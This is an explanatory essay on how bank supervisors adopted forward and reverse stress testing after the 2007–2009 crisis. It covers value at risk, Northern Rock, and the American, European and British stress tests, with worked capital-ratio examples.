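# Reverse stress testing and hypothetical adverse scenarios in financial supervision since 2008

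## What did banks rely on before 2008, and why did it miss the crisis?

Stress testing means estimating what would happen to a bank's finances if conditions turned very bad. The tester writes down a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates what the bank would lose in it. A stress test is usually defined as an evaluation of a bank's financial position under a "severe but plausible" scenario, made to help the bank reach decisions. This definition appears in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), published by the Basel Committee, the body in which bank supervisors from the major economies agree common standards. In a reverse stress test, the tester assumes that the bank has failed and looks for events that could have brought it down.

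Supervisors took up both methods in earnest after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when banks that had looked safe on the measures then in use lost far more than those measures allowed for. Both methods challenge claims of safety, and in principle they can be applied outside banking, including to the claims AI developers make about their models. The failure that led to these methods is easier to understand with some idea of what keeps a bank in business.

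### Two ways for a bank to fail

A bank borrows from depositors and investors and lends the money on. Its capital is the part of its funding that it never has to pay back: what shareholders put in, plus the profits that the bank has kept. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against saying that banks "hold" capital, because capital is a source of money that the bank has already put to use. When loans go bad, the shareholders' stake shrinks to absorb the loss, leaving depositors' claims intact.

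If a bank has £100 of assets and £95 of debts, its capital is £5. If borrowers then fail to repay £3, its assets fall to £97, its capital falls to £2 and it carries on. If they fail to repay £6, the bank has £94 to meet debts of £95 and is insolvent. Because some assets are riskier than others, supervisors give each class of asset a weight and compare capital with the weighted total. If the original £100 of assets counts as £50 after weighting, the bank's capital ratio is 5/50, or 10%. A bank can raise that ratio by finding more capital or by holding fewer or less risky assets.

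The other way a bank can fail is by running out of cash, which can happen even if its loans are sound. Depositors and short-term investors can ask for their money back quickly, while mortgages take decades to repay. To cover withdrawals, the bank holds liquid assets, meaning cash and things it can sell fast without a large discount. If so many lenders leave at once that these assets run out, the bank defaults.

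Capital and funding problems tend to cause each other. Doubts about a bank's capital drive its lenders away, and a bank that must sell assets in a hurry gets low prices for them, which reduces its capital. In *Beyond the sum of its parts*, a recent paper that models the British banking system, Covi and Škrinjarić put the average probability that a bank defaults within a year at 0.7% and attribute about a third of that risk to this kind of amplification.

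A supervisor is the public authority that checks whether each bank has enough capital and liquid assets, and can require it to raise more. The case for supervision is that a bank's failure hurts people who never dealt with it, so governments tend to step in. The expectation of rescue encourages banks to hold less capital and gives their lenders less reason to object. Farag and colleagues explain that the British supervisor tries to ensure that a failing bank does not disrupt payments and lending, rather than trying to prevent every failure.

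Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, failed by the second route. It funded its lending largely through wholesale markets, by borrowing from other institutions and selling packages of mortgages. In August 2007 that funding dried up. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had received emergency support from the Bank of England. The Treasury Select Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) recounts that by the next day Britain's first bank run since Victorian times had begun. *The Turner Review*, the March 2009 account of the crisis by Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), attributes the failure to the loss of funding, which came before bad loans were evident.

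Northern Rock's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, told Members of Parliament that the bank had stress-tested its business against a 40% fall in house prices, but not against a freeze in the world's funding markets. The Independent's *Rock chiefs say they were victims of circumstance* quotes him as saying, "What wasn't stress-tested was the event deemed implausible". The Treasury Select Committee rejected this defence and blamed the directors for a "reckless" dependence on wholesale funding. The bank's supervisor, the FSA, had also considered trouble at Northern Rock unlikely. MPA's *FSA admits Northern Rock lessons* reports that its head, Hector Sants, admitted this to the same committee and said his staff should have run extreme stress tests.

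### Value at risk

Large banks that traded securities relied mainly on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, traces VaR's rise to the stock market crash of October 1987. Two years later, JP Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a report at 4.15 each afternoon on how much the bank could lose if the next day was relatively bad. JP Morgan published its method in 1996, and supervisors began adding VaR to their rules soon afterwards.

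Jorion sets out the calculation in the standard textbook on VaR. The bank uses market data to work out how its risk factors, such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates, have tended to move. It then works out how each of its positions responds to those factors. Combining the two gives a distribution of possible profits and losses for the whole portfolio, and VaR is a single point on that distribution.

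Suppose a bank calculates what its present portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. If the portfolio would have lost more than £6 million on exactly five of those days, or 1% of them, the bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is £6 million. The Basel Committee's *Market Risk Amendment* (2005), which governed trading portfolios before the crisis, required a ten-day figure at the 99% level and allowed banks to scale up a shorter-period figure by the square root of time, which here gives £6 million × √10, or about £19 million. The supervisor then multiplied the bank's average VaR over the past 60 business days by at least three, so if its VaR had been steady, this bank would need roughly £57 million of capital against its trading risks.

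A VaR figure marks where the worst one per cent of outcomes begins, but not how bad they get. The five days in the example might have lost the bank £7 million each or £700 million each, and VaR would be £6 million either way. The rules also required only one year of data, so a bank could comply fully using a record that contained no crisis. The multiplier of three was then its only margin for anything missing from that record.

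### What a calm decade does to the numbers

A textbook case shows the effect of a calm window. If losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then VaR at the 99% level is 2.33 × σ, so any error in σ causes a proportional error in VaR. If the true σ is four times the estimate, the bank's threshold of 2.33 estimated standard deviations is only 0.58 true ones, and the chance of a daily loss beyond it is about 28%. The bank expects such a loss on one trading day in a hundred, but it occurs more than once a week on average.

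Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the British economy in 1998–2007, which he called the Golden Decade, with records going back to 1857. Annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) was roughly four times as variable over the long run, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the calm decade. Unemployment was about 5 times as variable over the long run, inflation 7 times and earnings 12 times.

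He also applied the FSA's own standard, which required banks to simulate a stress of a severity seen once in 25 years. In 2007 the worst growth figure of the previous 25 years was a fall of 1.4%, but on the full record the average one-in-25-year outcome was a fall of 3.8%. A bank that looked back 25 years, well beyond the calm decade, would still have prepared for a fall less than half as large as the full record warranted.

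For market prices, the recent record was misleading in a different way. In Haldane's figures, the standard deviation of monthly changes in British share prices is 4.1% for both the calm decade and the whole period since 1693, so comparing the two would have revealed nothing wrong. But kurtosis, a measure of how much of the spread comes from rare extreme values, is 3.8 for the decade and 62.3 for the long record. The textbook error of using the wrong σ therefore describes the economy better than it describes a share portfolio, for which the recent past showed the size of an ordinary month's change but gave hardly any indication of how bad an extreme month could be.

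In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that his firm was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane calculated that, under a normal distribution, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should occur about once in the age of the universe. The reasonable conclusion is that the moves Viniar described did not follow a normal distribution.

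The error also affected prices. A put option on shares is insurance that pays out if share prices fall below a set level. Haldane estimated how much a seller in mid-2007 would have undercharged by relying on the calm decade instead of the long-run record. The shortfall was around 45% for insurance that pays as soon as prices drop and closer to 90% for insurance that pays only after prices have halved, so protection against the most severe falls was the most underpriced.

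He also recalculated VaR for a group of large British banks from their own share prices. Adding the crisis to the sample raised the figures by almost 60% on average. The increase shows how much VaR depended on the choice of sample period, but it is weaker evidence than it may look, since adding a crash to any sample raises the measured risk, and nobody could have added this one in 2006.

Haldane explained why so few people objected by pointing to disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate the probability of bad outcomes, especially rare ones that happened long ago. He took the idea from research in psychology. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall one, so their estimate falls as the last disaster recedes, and below some level they treat the probability as zero. This is hard for people who share the bias to argue with because it resembles good reasoning. Each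 quiet year is some evidence of safety, so someone who lowers their estimate of danger after ten of them seems to be handling the data carefully. Models that need a lot of recent, frequent data lower their estimates in the same way.

He acknowledged that officials had the same weakness, but suggested that the authorities design the scenarios, partly because they "ought to be more immune" to it. The FSA rated the danger at Northern Rock as low, which is a reason to doubt that.

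*The Turner Review* describes a feedback loop that adds to the problem of past turmoil dropping out of VaR calculations. When markets are calm, measured VaR is low, so banks need little capital to trade and they take larger positions. Their trading makes markets more liquid and calmer still. When confidence breaks, volatility and VaR rise, banks cut their positions together, and the selling increases volatility further. Because low measured risk encourages banks to take more actual risk, the gap between the two can be widest just before a crash.

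RiskMetrics, the firm that grew out of JP Morgan's method, partly defended VaR in *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus*. It argued that the FSA had given some wrong reasons for setting the measure aside, though it offered good reasons of its own and still saw a place for short-term measures. Bookstaber (2009), testifying to Congress, called it "well known that VaR cannot measure crisis risk". If so, the fault lay less with the formula than with the people who treated it as a measure of safety in general. Losses in most banks' trading portfolios had been significantly higher than the minimum capital under the old rules, so in July 2009 the Basel Committee required a second, "stressed" VaR, calculated on a year of heavy losses. This ensures that the data include a bad period, but the calculation still relies on a past crisis, and the next one may be of another kind.

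### Correlation and other people's banks

VaR for a whole bank also depends on correlation, the degree to which different assets move together. Spreading money across many assets lowers risk only so far as they don't all fall at once. For n equal positions, each with standard deviation σ, and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ).

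With 100 positions, each with a standard deviation of 10%, and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the portfolio's standard deviation is 3.3%. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the portfolio's standard deviation nearly triples to 9.5%, even if the bank hasn't bought or sold anything.

Correlations rise like this in a crisis because frightened investors sell whatever they can. The Basel Committee had recognised this pattern before 2008. In the same rules that let banks rely on correlations from one year of recent data, it noted that some correlations had come close to 1 or −1 for several days during the 1987 crash, the European currency crises of 1992–93 and the bond market fall of 1994. It also proposed that banks recalculate their portfolios with volatilities and correlations at the extremes of their historical range as a test.

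Haldane extended the argument from the assets within one bank to the banks within a system. A bank that lends to another needs to know whether the borrower is sound, which depends on whether the borrower's own borrowers are sound, and so on. He called the resulting spillovers network externalities, because one bank's failure imposes losses on others that had no part in its decisions and no way to price those losses. As a rough measure of the effect, he calculated each large British bank's VaR assuming that other institutions were under stress at the same time. The median rose by around 40%, and some banks' VaR almost doubled. He pointed out that a revision of that size could decide whether a firm survives if its assets are more than twenty times its capital.

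Banks also lacked information. To work out how the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 would affect it, a bank would have needed a map of the whole financial network, which neither the banks nor the authorities had. Even a bank that had studied all of its own history would have missed those effects, so this part of the failure was not wilful blindness.

### The stress tests that already existed

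Stress tests were supposed to cover what VaR left out, since VaR described only ordinary markets. The Basel Committee required any bank that wanted to use its own VaR model to have a "rigorous and comprehensive" stress testing programme. By May 2004 stress testing was widespread. The Committee on the Global Financial System's *Stress testing at major financial institutions* (2005), a survey by central banks, recorded around 960 tests at 64 banks and securities firms in 16 countries.

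The simplest kind, a sensitivity test, moves one or more risk factors by a set amount (say, interest rates up by 200 basis points) without specifying what event would cause the move. A scenario test starts from an event and moves many factors together. A historical scenario replays a real crisis. Popular choices in the survey were the 1987 crash, the Asian crisis of 1997, the Russian default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998, and the market turmoil after the attacks of September 2001. A hypothetical scenario uses an invented event.

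Even historical scenarios left room for judgement. In an earlier census, described by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 2001, central banks found that firms used very different shock sizes for what was supposedly the same event.

Most of the stress tests in the survey dealt with traded securities, which have a market price every day. Tests of loan books were less frequent, and the firms themselves said that these lagged far behind. Firms also knew that their own selling could push prices down further in a crisis, an effect that would cause much of the damage three years later. The Committee on the Global Financial System reported that firms rarely included this effect in their tests because it was difficult to measure.

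In May 2009 the Basel Committee published an assessment of how banks' stress tests had performed, drawing on discussions with banks and on supervisors' own work. Its most telling finding was that the scenarios banks labelled "severe" before the crisis typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, and usually much less. A bank can cover such a loss from three months' profit without touching its capital, so a test set at that level could hardly have shown a bank failing.

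The choice of scenarios had its own troubles. Historical ones could not capture the risks of products that had not existed in earlier crises, and those products, bonds built out of packages of subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), were at the centre of this one. Past episodes were also too short and too mild to serve as a guide. Hypothetical scenarios could have filled the gap, since nothing limits them to the past. But banks generally invented moderate ones, and the correlations built into the models behind them proved unreliable once events began to unfold. Where risk managers did propose something extreme or innovative, boards and senior managers often regarded it as implausible. (Haldane suspected a cruder motive too, namely that nobody inside a bank gained anything by running a severe test.)

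The Swiss bank UBS had several of these faults. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press account of the bank's own inquiry, its VaR and stress tests both relied on five years of "relatively positive growth", so the stress tests missed the same risks as VaR. UBS also failed to analyse the risks specific to the housing market, while its own analysts were warning about subprime loans. By 1 April 2008, its write-downs over nine months had reached $37.4 billion, then the largest reported by any bank, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

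Before the crisis, warnings in one part of a bank often seem not to have reached the rest. The Basel Committee describes banks whose retail lenders were cutting their exposure to subprime mortgages while their traders stayed optimistic about securities made from the same loans. Separate units ran separate tests, and business managers often did not find the results credible. At banks that were highly exposed to the crisis but came through it comparatively well, however, senior managers had taken an active interest in the tests and used the results in their decisions. This is the supervisors' impression, which they do not support with figures, and those banks may have been better run in other ways too.

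### The assumptions that failed

Underneath the scenarios lay conditions that banks relied on and did not test. The following four did the most harm.

- Markets would stay liquid. Banks assumed that they could go on selling structured securities, or that any interruption would be short, and lenders such as Northern Rock assumed that they could always borrow afresh. *The Turner Review* reprints figures from the International Monetary Fund on "haircuts", the share of a security's value that a lender will not lend against. For asset-backed securities the typical haircut was 3–5% in April 2007 and 50–60% in August 2008. An investor holding £100 of them needed at most £5 of its own money at the first date and at least £50 at the second.

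- Hedges would pay out. Many banks had bought protection on their mortgage securities from specialist bond insurers, the monolines. The insurers' own finances deteriorated at the same time as the securities they had insured, so the cover weakened just as the banks came to need it. The Basel Committee calls this wrong-way risk. By early 2009 the monolines' losses had passed $60 billion, and the insurer AIG had lost more than that again on credit derivatives alone, by Haldane's count.

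- New capital could be raised. At most banks, stress tests did not challenge beliefs about how quickly and cheaply a bank could find fresh capital, or sell or hedge its positions. In April 2008 UBS could still plan to raise money from investors. By October governments were putting capital into major banks to stop them collapsing.

- Risks off the balance sheet would stay there. Banks had set up separate vehicles to hold securities, with credit lines or just their good name behind them. When the vehicles could no longer borrow, banks took them back.

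Banks relied on assumptions about what others would do. They assumed that a buyer would turn up, that an insurer would be solvent, and that investors would still want bank shares. These assumptions were reasonable when one bank was in trouble, but they failed because many banks were in trouble together. If a scenario hits a single bank's loans and leaves everyone else unharmed, these assumptions will still look sound, however steep the fall in house prices.

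Some of them had probably never been put into words. People had stated others but set them aside, like the feedback from forced sales that firms found too hard to measure, or the market freeze that Applegarth said had been "deemed implausible". A better search for scenarios might turn up the first kind, but somebody had already thought of the second kind, and the board lacked a reason to take it seriously.

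## How does a supervisory stress test with a hypothetical scenario work?

In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor writes the scenario and every bank in the test goes through it. A bank therefore can't ignore an event because it thinks it implausible, as Northern Rock's directors could with a funding freeze. The result can affect how much capital each bank needs. Most of the calculation is ordinary accounting, but choosing the scenario and building the models that turn it into losses require judgement.

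### From a recession to a capital ratio

A scenario is a table of numbers with a row for each quarter and a column for each variable. The US Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* has 28 variables. Sixteen describe the American economy, including unemployment, house prices, share prices and several interest rates. The other twelve give growth, inflation and exchange rates for the euro area, Britain, Japan and developing Asia. In the "severely adverse" version, investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk. Share prices fall 58% within three quarters, and unemployment climbs from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027.

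High unemployment costs a bank money only when borrowers stop paying, so the next step is a model that links the two. The IMF's *Macrofinancial Stress Testing* (2012), a guide by the International Monetary Fund's staff, describes such models. They estimate from past data how two quantities have moved with the economy: the probability of default, which is the share of loans that go bad, and the loss given default, which is the share of a bad loan that the bank never recovers. For any group of loans,

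loss = loans × probability of default × loss given default.

For example, a bank might have 800 in loans, of which 2.25% default in normal times. In past recessions, the default rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for each percentage point increase in unemployment. If unemployment rises by five points in the scenario, the model predicts a default rate of 2.25 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.25%. Loans worth 50 then default, and the bank recovers half of that amount and loses 25.

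Most borrowers keep paying interest even in a recession. If the bank starts with capital of 60 and earns 10 over the same period after running costs, it ends with 60 + 10 − 25 = 45, ignoring tax and dividends. With risk-weighted assets of 500, its capital ratio falls from 12% to 9%. The tester compares the lowest ratio over the period with a minimum, called the hurdle rate. The American minimum is 4.5%, so this bank passes easily.

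The weak assumption is the figure of 0.8, which comes from earlier recessions. If defaults rose twice as fast this time, by 1.6 points for each point of unemployment, 10.25% of the loans would go bad. The bank would lose 41 and its ratio would end at 5.8% in the same scenario. The estimated losses therefore depend on history even when the scenario is wholly invented. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current guidance, *Stress testing* (2026), recognises "model overlays", where experts alter the model's results, but someone must first suspect that the old relationship between unemployment and defaults will not hold.

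Real tests repeat this calculation for each type of loan and each quarter, then add losses on securities. According to the IMF guide, a test may leave out bonds that the bank intends to hold to maturity, on the reasoning that the issuer will repay them in full unless it defaults. In the American test, banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock, and those with large trading or custody businesses face the default of their biggest counterparty.

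The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects the combined income and losses of the 32 banks in the 2026 test over nine quarters. The banks earn $1,270 billion in net interest and $995 billion in other income, and spend $1,546 billion on running costs, which leaves $719 billion. They then set aside $635 billion for bad loans and lose another $83 billion on trading, securities and other items. The result is a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion, which is negligible for banks of this size.

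Their combined capital ratio nevertheless drops from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%. The low point comes in the fourth quarter, because banks have to provide for bad loans early in a recession while their income arrives gradually. On risk-weighted assets of about $12.6 trillion, the fall of 1.6 percentage points is roughly $200 billion of capital, which the total for the nine quarters would not show.

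Income can affect a bank's capital ratio as much as losses do. Synchrony, which lends mainly through credit cards, loses 20.7% of its loans, the highest rate among the 32 banks tested, but earns so much on the rest that its ratio slips only from 12.6% to 12.5%. First Citizens loses 8.6% of its loans, and its ratio falls from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest in the test. If the 32 banks earned a tenth less than the models project, they would have $72 billion less capital, which would lower their combined ratio by nearly 0.6 percentage points.

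Projections of income therefore deserve as much suspicion as projections of losses. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains in its summary of the 2026 results that strong recent interest income raises projected income under stress in its current models. A good year therefore improves a bank's projected results in the next test, though the harsh scenario limits the effect.

### The American test of 2009

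Banks and central banks had made calculations of this kind for years, but the public paid little attention until the spring of 2009, when investors did not know which large American banks were still sound. Between late February and 7 May, three federal agencies examined the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that the work took more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists, and that the 19 firms held two-thirds of the assets and more than half of the loans in the American banking system.

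The agencies used two scenarios, one close to what forecasters then expected and a worse one in which unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. They tested whether each bank would still have enough capital at the end of that year, including common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets. According to newspaper headlines collected by beSpacific, a legal research blog, the agencies estimated losses of up to $599 billion and found that ten firms needed a total of $75 billion in new capital.

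The exercise differed from the banks' own tests in two ways. First, the agencies published each bank's results by name, so investors could compare the banks on one set of assumptions. Second, a bank with a shortfall had to fill it, and the Treasury's Capital Assistance Program would provide capital if private investors did not. Without that offer, publishing a shortfall might have started the run that the agencies wanted to prevent.

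The IMF guide credits the programme with helping to restore confidence in the banks. It is hard to say how much of the recovery the test produced, because the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and the Federal Reserve was lending heavily. But the test established stress testing in the United States, and Congress made it a regular legal requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

### Three current designs

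The European Union and Britain developed public stress tests of their own, and the three systems differ on almost every point of design.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenario | Federal Reserve | European Systemic Risk Board, working with the ECB | Bank of England |
| Whose models produce the losses | The Federal Reserve's, using data from the banks | Mostly each bank's own, under a common method; supervisors challenge the results | Each bank's own; the Bank of England checks and adjusts the results |
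| May the balance sheet change? | No, its size stays roughly constant | No, banks replace maturing loans like for like | Yes, but banks must go on meeting demand for credit |
| What a bad result costs | A larger required buffer of capital | Higher capital guidance from the supervisor, which is not legally binding | Possibly a larger buffer; a bank below its hurdle rate must strengthen its capital |
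| Latest main result for the capital ratio | From 12.8% to 11.2% (2026) | Down 3.7 points to 12.0% (2025) | From 14.5% to 11.0% (2025) |

The falls in the last row cannot be used to rank the three banking systems, because the scenarios, models and accounting all differ. Even American results from different years are hard to compare. The fall in 2025 was 1.8 points, which the Federal Reserve attributed partly to unintended volatility in its own models, according to RegReport's *Feds 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). Only 22 banks took part in 2025, because some smaller ones are normally tested every other year, according to the Federal Reserve's background to the 2026 test (2026).

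If the supervisor's models are used, a bank cannot improve its result by choosing a model that predicts smaller losses. But one mistaken relationship, like the 0.8 in the example, then affects every bank's result at once. Banks' own models can reflect features specific to their loans, but each bank has a reason to prefer the more favorable of two defensible estimates, so European and British supervisors spend much of the exercise disputing the banks' submissions.

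The rule on balance sheets deals with one of the assumptions that failed in 2008. Suppose the example bank responds to the recession by lending less, and cuts its risk-weighted assets from 500 to 450. Its ratio would then fall to 10% instead of 9%. One bank could do this, but if they all did, firms and households would lose access to credit and the recession would get worse. The American and European tests fix the size of the balance sheet so that banks cannot count on lending less. In the 2026 American results, risk-weighted assets stay within half a per cent of where they began. The British test allows the balance sheet to change but requires banks to keep lending, and the Bank of England decides which of a bank's proposed management actions to accept.

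In the United States, a formula uses a bank's test result to set its capital requirement. A bank needs the 4.5% minimum, plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, plus a surcharge if it is one of the most systemically important, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The buffer is the fall in the bank's ratio in the test plus a year of planned dividends as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. If the example bank plans dividends of 2.5, or 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, then a fall from 12% to 9% gives a buffer of 3.5% and a total requirement of 8%. With the harsher default model, the fall is 6.2 points and the requirement becomes 11.2%. The bank still passes, since 5.8% is above 4.5%, but it now needs almost all of its 12% to meet the requirement. A bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks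 and bonuses.

So for an American bank the size of the fall matters more than whether it passes. But the 2026 results have not changed any bank's requirement, because in February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. On 30 September it approved the new rules by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules include averaging each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language news report, the averaging begins in 2028, and banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, of which only the more damaging will count. The same report says the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level.

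### How severe is severe enough?

Supervisors have to write harsher scenarios than the mild ones banks chose before the crisis, and defend them to the banks that bear the consequences. The Federal Reserve does this partly with published rules of thumb, which it calls guides. The best known guide concerns unemployment.

Under the version adopted in 2019, unemployment rises by three to five percentage points over six to eight quarters. The three-to-five-point range reflects the severe American recessions since the Second World War. If unemployment starts at 8%, for example, it peaks at between 11% and 13%. If the increase would leave unemployment below 10%, the scenario will in most cases raise it to at least 10%. In recent years unemployment has been so low that this floor has determined the peak. To reach 10%, the 2025 scenario added 5.9 points to a starting rate of 4.1%, and the 2026 scenario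 added 5.5 points to a starting rate of 4.5%.

The imagined fall is therefore larger when the economy is doing better, whereas value at risk gave lower estimates of losses in good times. A fixed floor also keeps the scenario severe as memories of the last disaster fade. The guide for house prices has a similar floor, under which the ratio of house prices to incomes falls by at least a quarter, or to its low following the 2007–2009 crisis if that is lower.

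The Federal Reserve long relied more on its own judgement for other variables. In October 2025 its staff proposed guides for seven more domestic variables in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025). Each guide gives a range of values, and for 2026 the Federal Reserve generally chose values in or near the most severe third, partly because share prices had risen about 41% in two years. It then used a small model of the economy to calculate the path of GDP, incomes and inflation that would fit the chosen rise in unemployment.

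The figures for the last two years can be set beside what happened to the United States in its most recent banking crisis.

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario | 2007–2009 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in real GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% | about 4% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% | about 30% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% | 57% |

The 2026 scenario is hypothetical because nobody expects these events in this order from this starting point, but on these four measures its shocks are close in size to ones the country has already experienced. GDP falls much less than in the 2025 scenario for the same peak in unemployment, which shows how much discretion the designers have even when they follow a guide. Other parts are harsher than in 2025. Commercial property prices fall 39% instead of 30%, and the extra interest that medium-grade companies pay over the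 government rises to 5.7 percentage points instead of 5.0.

In both years short-term interest rates also fall almost to zero, as they did in 2008. Falling rates raise the price of bonds that banks already own, and these unrealised gains add $43 billion to the capital of the 32 banks in the 2026 test. A recession with rising interest rates would turn those gains into losses. The Bank of England chose this combination for its 2025 test, in which its main interest rate rose to 8%, unemployment reached 8.5% and house prices fell 28%. In the European scenario of the same year, worsening geopolitical tensions reduced the EU's GDP by 6.3%.

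There is a good argument for keeping hypothetical scenarios close to past events. A board can hardly call an event implausible when it happened within living memory, and a supervisor who must justify a costly result needs stronger grounds than imagination. The Basel Committee's guidance accepts scenarios that depart from history when new weaknesses have appeared or the data contain no severe crisis. US data contain a severe crisis, so the case for departing from history there depends on first identifying a new weakness.

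A scenario also doesn't test for risks that its variables leave out. None of the 28 variables in the American scenario measures whether depositors are withdrawing their money or whether other institutions are still willing to lend to a particular bank, so a bank funded like Northern Rock could pass the test and still run out of cash.

### Testing how firms react to one another

All of these tests calculate losses mainly bank by bank, so they largely leave out forced selling and the other reactions that the Basel Committee calls feedback or second-round effects. These effects can be larger than the original shock. If investors have to sell £10 billion of bonds, and each round of selling lowers prices enough to force another round half as large, total sales are 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = £20 billion. If each pound of sales instead forces a further k pounds, where k is below 1 and depends on how other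 firms behave, total sales are the first round divided by 1 − k. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the total to £40 billion, so a modest error in k can change the estimate a great deal.

In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from June 2023 to November 2024, the Bank of England asked around 50 firms how they would respond to a severe, hypothetical ten-day shock to financial markets. The firms included banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. The shock drew on two recent episodes, but the Bank made it worse than either. The first was the rush for cash in March 2020. The second was the British government bond crisis of September 2022, when pension schemes that had borrowed against their bonds had to sell them as prices fell.

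The exercise had two rounds. First, each firm said how the market moves would affect it and how it would respond, including what it would sell, whom it would ask for loans, and which requests it would refuse. The Bank then combined the answers, worked out their effect on markets, and went back to the firms with the results. A fund that had planned to sell corporate bonds now had to account for other funds selling the same bonds.

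The most useful finding was that some funds expected to borrow more cash against their government bonds than banks said they would lend. A test of the funds or the banks alone would probably have missed this, because each side's plans looked sensible by themselves. The Bank also found that the sterling corporate bond market could seize up under the combined selling. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension schemes had built larger reserves since 2022.

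No firm passed or failed, and none had to raise capital because of the exercise. This probably made it easier for firms to answer candidly, but they were still predicting how they would act under losses they were not actually facing. In December 2025 the Bank began a second, similar exercise on private equity and private credit, where prices are harder to observe and less is known about who lends to whom.

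## What is a reverse stress test, and how does a bank carry one out?

In all of these exercises, the supervisor supplies an event and the firms work out the damage. In a reverse stress test, a bank starts by assuming that it has failed and then works out what could have caused the failure.

A reverse test usually has many answers, unlike a forward test, which has one. Take the bank from the earlier example, with capital of 60, loans of 800 and risk-weighted assets of 500, and suppose it counts as failed once its capital ratio falls to the American minimum of 4.5%, which means capital of 22.5. The bank earns 10 over the period, so it fails if it loses 60 + 10 − 22.5 = 47.5 on its loans. If it recovers half of each bad loan, 11.9% of its loans have to default. If defaults respond to unemployment as they did in past recessions, that takes a rise in unemployment of 12 percentage points, which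 sounds unlikely. But if they respond twice as strongly, a rise of six points is enough, or about four and a half if the bank also earns nothing.

The possible causes of failure therefore include wrong assumptions as well as bad events. Anyone searching for ways to reach 4.5% will quickly find the assumed link between unemployment and defaults, because doubling its strength halves the size of the recession needed. But they won't find causes that the formula leaves out, such as lenders withdrawing their money.

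### Where the requirement came from

The FSA had described reverse stress testing before the crisis. In *Stress testing: A regulators view*, Brough (2008), an official in the FSA's risk review department, told a conference that a 2005 FSA discussion paper had named three types of stress test. The last was a reverse test to explore a firm's "point of failure". The discussion paper placed no requirements on firms. Two years after it was published, Northern Rock failed in a way that neither the bank nor the FSA had tested.

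In August 2008 the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group, an industry body, recommended reverse stress tests to large firms, and in December the FSA proposed making them compulsory. According to the trade-press report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the FSA thought British firms were still choosing scenarios that were too mild and too short. It also suspected moral hazard, with managers preparing for moderate trouble they felt able to handle and expecting the authorities to step in if anything worse happened to the whole market.

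The Basel Committee included reverse stress tests in its international principles in May 2009. In Principle 9, it told banks to work out which scenarios could threaten their survival and "thereby uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks". A bank starts from a known outcome, such as a breach of the required capital ratios, insolvency or a shortage of cash. In the Committee's example, a bank with large holdings of complex credit products asks what could cause losses across all of them, and then whether its hedges would still work if trading had stopped and the firms that sold them were also weak.

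The FSA published its final rule in December 2009. In Global Custodian's *FSA Enhances Stress Testing Regime*, Paul Sharma, the FSA's director of prudential policy, called reverse stress testing "a separate, but complementary exercise" to the tests banks used to plan their capital. The rule applied to banks, building societies and most insurers from 14 December 2010, and to the larger investment firms from 28 March 2011.

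### Failure as a loss of confidence

The FSA's rule, whose text survives in the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing*, required a firm to "test its business plan to failure". The plan fails when the firm can no longer carry on its business because the market has lost confidence in it. This might happen when most of its counterparties refuse to deal with it, or when its shareholders refuse to put in more money. According to the guidance, a firm may reach this point well before its financial resources run out.

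This definition is wider than a breached capital ratio, and Northern Rock shows why the FSA wanted it. Short-term lenders cannot directly observe a bank's financial condition. A lender who waits for the accounts to prove insolvency will be among the last to get any money out, so it makes sense to withdraw on suspicion. A bank that loses enough of its lenders fails whatever its capital ratio. If the test counted a bank as failing only when its capital ratio fell to 4.5%, the bank could correctly report that it would take at least a 12-point rise in unemployment to make it fail, without ever considering its funding.

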